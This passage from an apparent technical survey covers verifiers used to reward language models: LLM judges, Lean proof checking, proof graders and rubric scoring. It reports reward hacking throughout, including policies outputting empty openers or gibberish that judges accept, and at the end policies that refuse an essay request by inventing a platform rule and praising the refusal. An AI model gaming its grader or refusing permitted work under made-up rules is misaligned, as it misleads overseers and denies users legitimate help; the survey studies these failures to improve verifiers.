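Besides the question and the two answers, the prompt usually includes instructions for comparing them. Huang and colleagues, who used GPT-4o's verdicts as their standard of correctness, told the model it did not need to answer the question itself. It had to explain step by step whether the two answers meant the same thing, then give a score of 1 or 0. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked for only YES or NO, and told the judge to answer NO if the solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous.

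The judge may receive the policy's whole response or only the final answer that a program has extracted. With the whole response, the judge can find an answer that the program would miss, but it has to read a long trace that may contain several candidate answers.

Designers also differ on whether to show the judge the question. The question can resolve ambiguities in the two answers, such as whether a number is an angle. But Huang and colleagues left it out for judges with no special training, because small models tended to overthink the comparison. One small DeepSeek model correctly matched 45° with π/4 by converting degrees to radians.

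Most judges return one of two verdicts. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of judges with a third verdict, "invalid", for responses that break off, repeat themselves or refuse to answer, and for faulty questions. About 7% of the examples in the paper's test set are in this category. A designer could use this verdict to leave such rollouts out of training instead of scoring them as wrong.

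### Kinds of judge

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that follows written instructions. A trained judge has also been fine-tuned on answers whose correct verdicts are known.

In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a family of 14 judges with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. They collected 191,600 responses from 19 language models to questions from 24 datasets, and selected a portion for training. GPT-4o labelled each selected response twice, using different prompts, and people checked the harder mathematics problems and the cases where the two labels disagreed. The researchers then added variations, such as equivalent formulas and renumbered multiple-choice options, to produce a training set of 43,204 examples.

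Liu and colleagues focused on difficult cases by discarding examples on which three Qwen models agreed, since even weak judges could handle them. For answers containing formulas, they had a DeepSeek model generate up to three equivalent versions and checked these with computer algebra. They also studied why judges went wrong and created training examples for the common mistakes. One such mistake was accepting an equivalent but unsimplified formula when the question asked for a simplified one.

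A judge can be generative, meaning it reasons in text before giving its verdict, or discriminative, meaning it outputs only the verdict. The xVerify judges are discriminative. General-Verifier, a trained judge with 1.5 billion parameters that appears in several of the studies below, is generative. A prompted judge can be either, depending on its instructions.

### Accuracy on answers that the rules rejected

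Huang and colleagues tested judges on mathematics answers that math-verify had rejected, since only these could include false negatives for a judge to correct. The answers came from the same reasoning model and four mathematics sets as their test of rule-based checkers, and the table gives averages over the sets.

| Judge | Kind | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | none | 17% | 44% |
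| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Prompted | 66% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Prompted | 68% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Prompted | 84% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | Prompted | 79% | 59% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier 1.5B | Trained, generative | 73% | 62% |
| xVerify 0.5B | Trained, discriminative | 79% | 62% |
| xVerify 3B | Trained, discriminative | 90% | 78% |
| General-Verifier 1.5B | Trained, generative | 90% | 86% |

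About one in six of the rejected answers was right, as the precision of random guessing shows. Even the best prompted judge in the table missed about 40% of these correct answers. Training helped considerably. For example, the recall of R1-Distill-Verifier, Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned version of the small DeepSeek model, was 13 points higher.

These comparisons were unusually hard because they excluded the answers that math-verify had accepted. With those answers included, General-Verifier's recall was between 96% and 98% on the four problem sets, and its precision was at least 98%. The small DeepSeek judge recognised only 72% to 78% of right answers, compared with 88% to 95% for math-verify. A judge that reasons at length can end up rejecting an obvious match, so replacing a rule-based checker with a small judge can increase false negatives.

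### Results on broader benchmarks

Two groups independently published a benchmark called VerifyBench in 2025. Yan and colleagues' version has 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with one right and one wrong response. At least two people checked every response. A harder set, VerifyBench-Hard, contains 1,000 responses on which five strong language models had split three to two.

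| Verifier | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.0% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 81.1% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 92.0% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| xVerify 0.5B | 82.5% | 78.1% |
| xVerify 8B | 92.0% | 83.1% |
| CompassVerifier 3B | 90.0% | 84.6% |
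| CompassVerifier 32B | 92.6% | 87.9% |

Most of the larger judges did well on the ordinary set. Scores on the hard set are harder to interpret because 709 of its 1,000 responses are wrong, so a verifier that rejected everything would score 70.9%, only slightly below GPT-4o. This imbalance probably also explains why math-verify, which usually errs by rejecting correct responses, did better than GPT-4o there.

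The way Yan and colleagues chose the hard responses also put five of the judges at a disadvantage. At most three of the five could be right about any response, so their average accuracy could not be much above 60%. Qwen3 32B was one of the five, so its score of 71.8% is lower than it would be on an independently chosen set. The trained judges were not among the five, so part of their lead may come from the selection.

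Judges often failed when an answer contained several values in a different order from the reference, or when an expression was correct but not simplified. GPT-4o was 94.8% accurate on numerical answers overall but 87.1% on those with multiple values. It was 78.1% accurate on equations.

The other *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,989 difficult questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Each has one response from a reasoning model, averaging about 4,500 tokens. The researchers gave judges either the extracted answer or the whole response, and limited their output to either 8 or about 4,000 tokens.

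When limited to 8 output tokens, the best xVerify judge was 89.1% accurate when given extracted answers and 91.0% accurate when given whole responses. Models that reason before answering could not produce a verdict within that limit. With a longer limit and whole responses, a prompted 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge was 91.1% accurate, compared with 90.9% for xVerify. Training therefore made a smaller judge that needed only a few tokens about as accurate as a larger one that could reason at length.

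Li and colleagues conclude that trained judges are stricter, while prompted judges recognise more varied wording but also accept more wrong answers. However, the difference in strictness depends on the setup. Given whole responses and the short limit, a prompted seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge accepted 94% of right answers, compared with 85% for the trained eight-billion-parameter xVerify, but its overall accuracy was lower, at 84% compared with 90%. With the longer limit, the Qwen judge accepted only 76% of right answers.

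Other comparisons show how much a judge's measured accuracy depends on the test conditions. On Chen and colleagues' own test set, the smallest xVerify judge was 96.9% accurate and GPT-4o 96.4%, whereas on Yan and colleagues' ordinary set GPT-4o was almost 11 points ahead. Zhao and colleagues measured 82.8% accuracy for GPT-4o mini on VerifyBench-Hard, compared with 72.3% in Yan and colleagues' test. They also found General-Verifier only 67.7% accurate on the ordinary set, although it had the highest recall in Huang and colleagues' table. Differences in prompts may account for some of these gaps. A published score is only a rough guide, so a designer needs to test the judge with the prompt and the kind of answers that training will use.

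### What judging costs

Chen and colleagues paid $13.09 for GPT-4o to judge their test set of 6,122 responses, and $20.15 when it reasoned before each verdict. Reasoning raised accuracy from 96.4% to 97.0% on that set, but lowered it from 96.2% to 95.9% on a second set made from other sources.

These prices come to about 0.2 and 0.3 cents per verdict, but Huang and colleagues' training runs produced 8,192 rollouts in each round of sampling. Judging all of them with GPT-4o at Chen and colleagues' prices would cost about $18 a round, or $27 with reasoning, and a run can last hundreds of rounds.

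Running an open model avoids the fee, but Yan and colleagues note that judging with a generative model can take about as much computation as producing the rollouts. Huang and colleagues reduced the computation by using a 1.5-billion-parameter judge only for answers that math-verify had rejected. Training still took 25.7% longer than with math-verify alone. A discriminative judge should need less computation than a generative judge of the same size because it generates so little text, although it still has to process the answer.

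### Replies that contain no answer

Zhao and colleagues discovered a more serious problem when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen policy on 30,000 questions, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When they tested the policy on 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of its responses were the same stock phrase for introducing reasoning, with nothing after it. Nearly all the rest were similar phrases. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses.

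A policy has little chance of recovering from this state, because a group in which the judge accepts every opener gives no training signal.

The researchers then tested a range of judges with ten replies that contained no answer, so every acceptance was a false positive. Some replies were blank or just a punctuation mark, and the others were stock openers in several languages. The table gives the average false-positive rate over the ten replies and five sets of questions, and the highest rate for any one reply on any one set.

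| Judge | Kind | Average accepted | Highest accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Prompted | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Prompted | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Prompted | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Prompted | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | Prompted | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Omni-Judge | Trained, generative | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| General-Verifier | Trained, generative | 9.7% | 87.0% |
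| Multi-sub RM | Trained, discriminative | 1.1% | 11.5% |

For training, the highest acceptance rate matters more than the average, because a policy needs only one reply that the verifier often accepts. General-Verifier rejected most of these replies almost every time, but it accepted one of them on 87% of a set of competition problems. A policy that could solve only a few of those problems would earn far more reward by giving that reply to all of them.

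Ordinary accuracy tests did little to reveal this. In the same study, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge was 94.3% accurate on VerifyBench. The wrong responses in such benchmarks are mostly attempts to answer the question, so the tests don't measure how a judge handles a reply with no attempt at an answer.

Huang and colleagues found similar weaknesses with 13 types of misleading reply, including empty symbols, gibberish and text designed to influence the judge. They tried each type on 471 mathematics problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model accepted 77.9% of the replies that imitated an explanation of an answer and 44.4% of the empty symbols. General-Verifier accepted up to 28.5% of the replies of a single type. For the six types in the main results, the two xVerify judges accepted at most 1.1% of the replies of any type.

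The researchers devised only some of these replies. Others emerged during training, when a policy learned to output single symbols and long stretches of gibberish because R1-Distill-Verifier accepted them. Fine-tuning had made that judge more accurate on ordinary answers, but it also raised the success rate of misleading prefixes from 21.7% to 35.0%.

### Why some judges are easier to fool

Huang and colleagues offer two reasons why generative judges are more vulnerable than discriminative ones. First, a generative judge writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and misleading text in the reply can steer that reasoning towards acceptance, whereas a discriminative judge gives its verdict without writing any reasoning. Second, a discriminative judge's training concentrates on separating right answers from wrong ones, which may teach it to ignore style and other irrelevant features. A generative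 judge has to learn to write whole explanations, so it may pick up more accidental associations between style and correctness.

Zhao and colleagues' results support part of this explanation but show that a short output isn't enough. They told all the prompted judges in the table to output only YES or NO, and several still accepted most of the empty replies. The most resistant judges in the two studies were xVerify, Multi-sub RM and two that Zhao and colleagues trained, all of which were trained to give a verdict without reasoning. Neither study trained the same judge both with and without reasoning, so it is unclear how much the short output contributed. Multi-sub RM was trained on verdicts from the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that did so badly in the table, so a judge doesn't necessarily share the weakness of the model it learned from.

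Zhao and colleagues asked four prompted judges to reason step by step and took the majority verdict from five attempts, with mixed effects. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 40.4% of the empty replies, up from 12.6%, as Huang and colleagues' explanation would predict. The 72-billion-parameter model still accepted 50.9%, down from 66.8%, and the two Llama judges improved on most of the question sets. The experiment added reasoning and voting together, so it can't separate their effects.

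Larger judges were not reliably safer either. Among Qwen2.5 models, Zhao and colleagues found low false-positive rates at 0.5 billion parameters, higher ones at 1.5 and 3 billion, low ones again at 7 and 14 billion, and high ones at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model was a poor judge in general, so its low rate does not make it a good choice. In Huang and colleagues' tests, larger models usually accepted fewer misleading replies, but not always. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model accepted 16.6% of one type, while the 14- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted none. Specialising in mathematics also seemed to make models more vulnerable. At 72 billion parameters, the mathematics version accepted 12.0% of the misleading replies on average, and the general version accepted 1.2%.

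Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges sometimes solve the problem themselves and compare their own answer with the reference, ignoring the policy's reply. They had noticed Claude 4 doing this occasionally. If the judge's solution is right, it matches the reference and the judge accepts the reply. To test this idea, they removed the question from the prompt so that the judge had nothing to solve. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school word problems and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

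Whether the prompt includes the question may also explain why the two studies report such different results for this model. In Huang and colleagues' accuracy tests, the prompt for untrained judges left out the question and told them to reject nonsensical answers. If the researchers used the same prompt for the misleading replies, the low rates are not surprising. Leaving out the question is a precaution that has little downside in mathematics, but many answers in other subjects can't be compared without it.

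The judges in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may have lower rates. But the results don't justify assuming that a newer or larger model is safe without testing it. Training on suitable examples did help. The better of the two judges Zhao and colleagues trained accepted only 0.1% of the empty replies on average.

### Why several judges may count as two

A designer might hope that a panel of judges would outvote any one judge's mistakes. This works well only if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth using the formula

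n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of each pair. A panel of nine is worth nine votes if the judges' errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), but only one vote if they all make exactly the same errors (ρ = 1).

Kohli gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most often chosen by 100 people. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

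The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that the majority would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had made the same number of errors independently. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

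Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that differed from the majority's. Comparing an answer with a reference is usually more clear-cut, so the correlation could be different there. But Kohli found a similar figure, 2.0 votes, when the panel had to choose the better of two responses.

*SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel to check labels for e-commerce data, reports that 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from another family helped more than giving an existing model a new prompt. The panel still outperformed every individual judge, so a panel can be useful, but far less than its size suggests.

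### Judges that run code

A judge can also use a program for exact calculations, such as the algebra needed to compare two long formulas. This combines a language model's ability to interpret varied answers with a program's reliability.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a judge called TIR-Judge that writes reasoning and Python code, receives the code's output, and continues until it reaches a verdict. They used reinforcement learning on about 26,000 examples that included mathematics, programming, safety and general conversation.

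TIR-Judge received no reward for a wrong verdict. For a right one, it received 1 if it also followed the required format, ran code without errors and made no more than three calls to the program, and 0.1 otherwise. On safety and general helpfulness, where calculation seldom helps, it could receive the full reward only if it used no code. It therefore had to learn when to use a program as well as how to use one.

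On seven benchmarks, TIR-Judge did better than judges that reasoned only in text, by up to 6.4% when scoring single responses and up to 7.7% when comparing pairs. Even when a judge uses code, the language model still decides what to calculate and what the result means, so a misleading reply could affect either decision. Because TIR-Judge works without a reference answer, its results don't show how much code would help a judge that only has to compare an answer with the reference.

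## Proofs and other work without an answer key

For some tasks, comparing a response with a stored answer can't establish whether it is right, so the verifier has to assess the work itself. Two valid proofs of the same theorem may have hardly a sentence in common, and a good reply to a medical question can take many forms.

Either a program or a language model can check a proof. A program called a proof assistant can check every step, but only if the theorem and its proof are written in a formal language. A language model can read an ordinary proof but may miss mistakes. For most other open-ended work, a language model is the only option, and it often scores responses against a list of criteria called a rubric.

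### What Lean checks

Lean is a widely used proof assistant. The following theorem, adapted from an example in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), states that if x equals y, then y equals x:

`theorem swap_sides (x y : Nat) (h : x = y) : y = x := by exact h.symm`

The part before `:=` is the statement. It introduces two natural numbers, x and y, and an assumption named h that x = y. The conclusion to prove is y = x. The part after `by` is the proof, written as commands called tactics. `h.symm` reverses the equation in h, and `exact` supplies the result as a proof of the conclusion.

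Lean first turns the tactics into a proof term, a complete formal record of the argument. A small trusted program called the kernel then works out what the term proves and compares this with the statement. Here both are y = x, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the proof term had been h itself, Lean would have reported a mismatch between x = y and y = x. Lean checks a proof of several hundred lines the same way, and persuasive writing has no effect on the result.

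### When the formal statement is wrong

A proof assistant's kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. It has no access to the original problem, so it can't check whether the statement expresses that problem correctly.

Subtraction shows how easily a statement's meaning can change in Lean. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The claim that a − b + b = a is true in ordinary arithmetic, but no policy could prove it for Lean's natural numbers, because when a is 2 and b is 3, the left side is 0 + 3 = 3. The claim that a − b is never negative is false for ordinary integers but trivial to prove for Lean's natural numbers.

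Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched for such faults in five Lean benchmarks. Their automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings across 13 versions of the benchmarks, with about 10,300 problems in total. Many versions share problems, so the same fault can count several times. Most findings are only warnings, such as a division with no guarantee that the divisor isn't zero. On one benchmark, a language model filtered out 35% of the warnings without removing any confirmed fault.

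The checkers proved that 398 of the findings were real faults. Half of these came from one benchmark, ProverBench, and concerned axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. If a problem file declares its own theorem as an axiom, a policy can "prove" the theorem by citing it. Another 79 faults were theorems that have a counterexample. Some other statements had contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows.

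Automatic checks can't find every mistranslation. One ProofNet problem omitted the condition that a space has finite dimension, and another formalization included an inequality but left out the question of when its two sides are equal. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also describe a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an AI system, Aristotle, resolved in a weaker form than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake until the system found a trivial proof.

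In training, a statement that is too weak produces false positives, and an unprovable one gives no signal. The researchers corrected the statements of 20 problems with proven faults, none of which two models had solved. After the corrections, one model solved three of the problems and the other solved two.

### Using Lean as a reward

A policy that writes proofs in Lean can receive its reward directly from the checker, but the software around the kernel also needs protection. Before Lean 4.20, a bug let one tactic report success without producing a kernel-checked theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, to this bug.

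The platform for *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, checks submissions strictly. It rebuilds the theorem from a stored copy, so a submission can't change what it has to prove. It allows only three standard axioms and runs each check in a fresh container without network access.

Lean can also give partial credit. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) scores individual tactics as well as whole proofs, and treats every tactic after the first error as wrong. Extra rewards need safeguards, however. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) gives a total reward of 2 instead of 1 when a single proof works for several candidate answers. The reward has to count equivalent answers such as 2 and 2.00 as one, or the policy could get the higher reward by writing the same number in two ways.

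### Translating ordinary mathematics into Lean

Most mathematical training problems are written in ordinary language, so using Lean requires translating them. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable the whole process is in *JURY-RL*, the system described earlier that tries to prove the policy's most common answer.

On the training problems, this system had a recall of 88.0% and a precision of 84.5%, so about one in six answers that passed the Lean check were wrong. Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to the stages before the proof check, such as translation, and not to Lean's core logic. A language-model judge had a lower precision, 75.9%, and a higher recall, 96.1%.

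A failed proof attempt is also hard to interpret, because the answer may be wrong, the translation may be faulty or the system may have missed a proof that exists. Giving every rollout zero would provide no training signal. JURY-RL instead compares the remaining answers with one another and favours those that agree.

Suppose four of eight rollouts answer 12, two answer 15, one answers 7 and one answers 9, and the system can't prove that 12 is right. Under JURY-RL's formula, the rollouts that answered 15 each get an advantage of +1.46, those that answered 7 and 9 each get −1.37, and those that answered 12 each get −0.04. The system therefore reinforces the second most common answer without checking it.

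The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks after training with each reward.

| Source of the reward | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored correct answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Language-model judge | 33.98 | 30.88 | 41.61 |
| Lean, with zero reward if no proof is found | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Lean, with JURY-RL's rule if no proof is found | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |

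The full method beat the judge on all three models. Without the rule for failed proofs, Lean did slightly worse than the judge on two of the models, so Lean's higher precision can't explain the whole advantage. Rewarding the unproved majority answer did much worse, averaging 28.26, 30.55 and 34.16.

These results concern final answers. A whole proof is harder to translate, because an error in translating any step can make a correct proof fail. *LeanSide* (2026) presents a system that uses Lean to check proofs written in ordinary language. Experts judged 56 of the 137 proofs from its user studies to be fully correct. The system marked 11 of these as containing an error and four as incomplete, so it failed to accept 27% of the correct proofs.

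Some areas of mathematics are also hard to formalize. MathArena, an evaluation platform described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), tests research-level proofs in Lean because language-model judges may be biased and human grading is slow. But a human reviewer first removes problems whose proofs would be too hard to formalize. Without that selection, models scored close to zero.

Two projects rely less on translating proofs into formal language. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) has the policy state each step of a logic problem together with the rule it uses and the earlier steps it depends on, so a formal checker has something precise to test. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean only to prepare training data. A language model writes each proof step in both words and Lean, and the verdict on the Lean version becomes the label for the version in words. The researchers labelled 10,634 proofs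 this way and used them to train a grader that reads only ordinary language. If the two versions of a step don't match, its label may be wrong.

### Training a language model to grade proofs

A proof grader reads the proof as written, so the proof doesn't need to be translated. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, then used its scores as a reward in training a model to write proofs.

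Researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs with an existing model, and had mathematicians score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof scored 0. They used these scores to train a grader, which had to list any problems it found in a proof and then score it. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

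This reward didn't depend on whether the listed problems were real, so the grader could earn full reward by correctly giving a proof 0 while citing a mistake that wasn't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader, called a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported problems were real and justified the score. They multiplied the first grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the proof scores stayed the same. This is weak evidence that the explanations became more truthful, because the meta-verifier that rated them had also supplied part of the training reward.

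The proof writer has to grade its own work too. If the output has the right format, its reward is

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × q

Here s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the score the writer gives its own proof, and q is the meta-verifier's rating of the writer's self-assessment. The table shows the reward when q is 1.

| Grader's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
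| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A policy that can't solve a problem gets more reward if its output acknowledges the failure than if it claims success, but a correct proof still gets far more.

As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the grader needed new training examples. The researchers ran the grader many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to check any problems the grader reported. A proof received a low score if the meta-verifier confirmed enough reports of a flaw, and a score of 1 if it confirmed none. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

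The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human competitor. Mathematicians assigned these scores, not the model's own grader. The model produced the proofs through a large search, which started with 64 proofs of each problem, graded each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Because the grader was used in both training and search, the results show that it was useful for the two combined but don't isolate its value as a reward.

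### What a strict proof grader still misses

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, used largely the same reward for Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open 550-billion-parameter model, but left out the self-grading part. They ran the same search procedure on 30 olympiad problems with the original model and with the version trained by reinforcement learning. A jury of three models from other companies gave the original 162 out of 210 points and the trained version 180. Each version graded its own proofs during the search, so the improvement could come from better writing, better grading or both.

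For the 2026 IMO, they combined the original model with this version and a second one fine-tuned on proofs and gradings. To decide when to stop searching, they had each trained version grade every proof eight times and accepted a proof only if all 16 gradings gave full marks. They compared this rule with others on 300 proofs, using the jury's verdicts as the standard.

| Graders | Full marks needed | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
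|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Version trained by reinforcement learning | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned version | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both trained versions | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The sample contained an unusually large share of difficult proofs, so the error rates would probably differ on ordinary ones. The strict rule makes sense for a search, where accepting a bad proof ends work on the problem but rejecting a good one only delays it. If used as a training reward, the rule would withhold credit from four in five correct proofs in this sample.

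One accepted proof received full marks in all 24 gradings by the three versions of the model, but the jury gave it 0. The proof relied on an invalid step, and a counterexample disproved its conclusion.

The jury also made grading mistakes. At the IMO, the system officially scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold. Both its internal graders and the jury had estimated about 32, because they gave too much credit to the proofs for the same two problems. The jury's verdicts in the table may therefore contain mistakes that the Nemotron graders share. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides expert grades for solutions to the 2025 US olympiad and a method for generating deceptive proofs, which can help test such graders more independently.

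Neither the DeepSeek nor the Nemotron project compared its grader with Lean. Their results show that a model can learn to write strong proofs without formal checking, but not which kind of verifier would train it better.

### How designers write rubrics

A grader's task is easier if it has a marking scheme for each problem. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, used such schemes to train a four-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a seven-point scheme for each problem. One scheme gives one point for an inequality, four for showing that a sequence is bounded and two for showing that it repeats. It also lists claims that earn nothing, and limits a proof with a certain gap to five points.

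Partial credit can distinguish between rollouts that all fail to prove the theorem, whereas a grader that only accepts or rejects would score them the same. When Qu and colleagues used 16 rollouts per problem, only 2% to 3% of their problems had no successful rollout.

The judge also has to be fast, since it grades every rollout. In preliminary tests, a 20-billion-parameter model reasoning moderately graded nearly as well as a 120-billion-parameter model reasoning at length, so Qu and colleagues used the smaller one. The trained policy scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style problems, and 57% when it could use up to two million tokens per problem. The rubrics don't account for all of this performance, because the policy had also learned from DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs before reinforcement learning began.

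Outside mathematics, a rubric might list what a good medical reply should mention and what it must avoid. Reference answers help in writing such a rubric. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Gunjal and colleagues in which policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, when trained on rubrics written with reference answers, and 32.0 when the rubrics were written without them. They also cite a study in which incomplete rubrics did limited harm, but reversing the meaning of the criteria reduced a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9.

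### Errors in the rubric and errors in the judge

Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever, and the rubric requires the reply to say that the dose depends on the child's weight. If the judge credits a reply that never mentions weight, it has made an error that a better judge would avoid. But a better judge would not help if the rubric has no criterion about unsafe medicines. A reply that recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children, may then earn full marks even though the judge has applied every criterion correctly.

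Judges make many errors on individual criteria. Gupta and Joshi report a test of 18 judges on disputed criteria. On the harder half of these criteria, accuracy ranged from 55.65% to 84.81%, with satisfied and unsatisfied criteria weighted equally.

A training study by Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak judge's grades with those of a panel of stronger models. On medical rubrics, the weak judge's false-positive rate was 10.3% and its false-negative rate was 6.8%. On science rubrics, the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%. In both subjects, the judge was more likely to give credit wrongly than to withhold it wrongly.

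Of the medical criteria that the weak judge newly credited, the share it credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training. The policy may have first learned to satisfy the criteria it could meet, so more of its later gains had to come from the judge's mistakes. This would also explain how a judge with a false-positive rate of about 10% could be wrong about most of the new credit it gave.

With a strong judge, the share of wrong credit did not grow in this way. But when other judges compared responses without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% of prompts. Those judges can also be wrong, but the result suggests that the policy had learned to satisfy the criteria while getting worse on qualities the rubric left out.

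Some weaknesses are easier for a policy to find than others. In a further study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases. Policies learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. They were quickest to exploit the biases most closely tied to the task.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons before scoring might be harder to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on general user requests, such as writing an essay. They treated gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the gold standard and had it score responses from 0 to 9.

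They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce these scores. Some learned to output only the score, while others also learned to imitate the large model's written reasoning and then went through a short period of reinforcement learning. The researchers used each small judge to train policies with four to eight billion parameters, and used gpt-oss-120b to score the results.

Policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned nearly perfect scores from those judges. The scores these policies got from the large model rose at first and then fell, which showed that the policies were hacking the reward. Larger judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

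With reasoning judges, the scores from both the small judge and gpt-oss-120b kept rising, but they were misleading. All 100 responses that Liu and colleagues inspected followed the same strategy. In one, the user had asked for a 350-word essay about habits that lead to success. The policy refused, claiming that the platform's rules forbade writing essays. It then added text that made the response appear to have ended, praised its own refusal and invented a rule to justify it.

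Both kinds of judge had therefore rewarded bad responses, but gpt-oss-120b detected only those that policies had learned from the non-reasoning judges. For several judges, the table shows how closely each agreed with gpt-oss-120b (100 is perfect agreement) and how gpt-oss-120b later scored the policies trained with that judge.

| Judge used in training | Agreement before training the policy | Scores from gpt-oss-120b |
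|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking exposed |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Reward hacking exposed |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | Became very high |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | Became very high |

A judge's agreement on ordinary responses did not predict the outcome of training. Rubrics that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each request gave the 14-billion-parameter judge the highest agreement in the table but didn't prevent reward hacking. Policies scored well with gpt-oss-120b only when their judge had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, not merely to reason, and they scored best when that reasoning was long. This is probably because the small judges had also learned gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses, so tricks that worked on them also worked on it.

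Liu and colleagues had already added warnings against manipulation to the judge's instructions. They then rewrote them to target this strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

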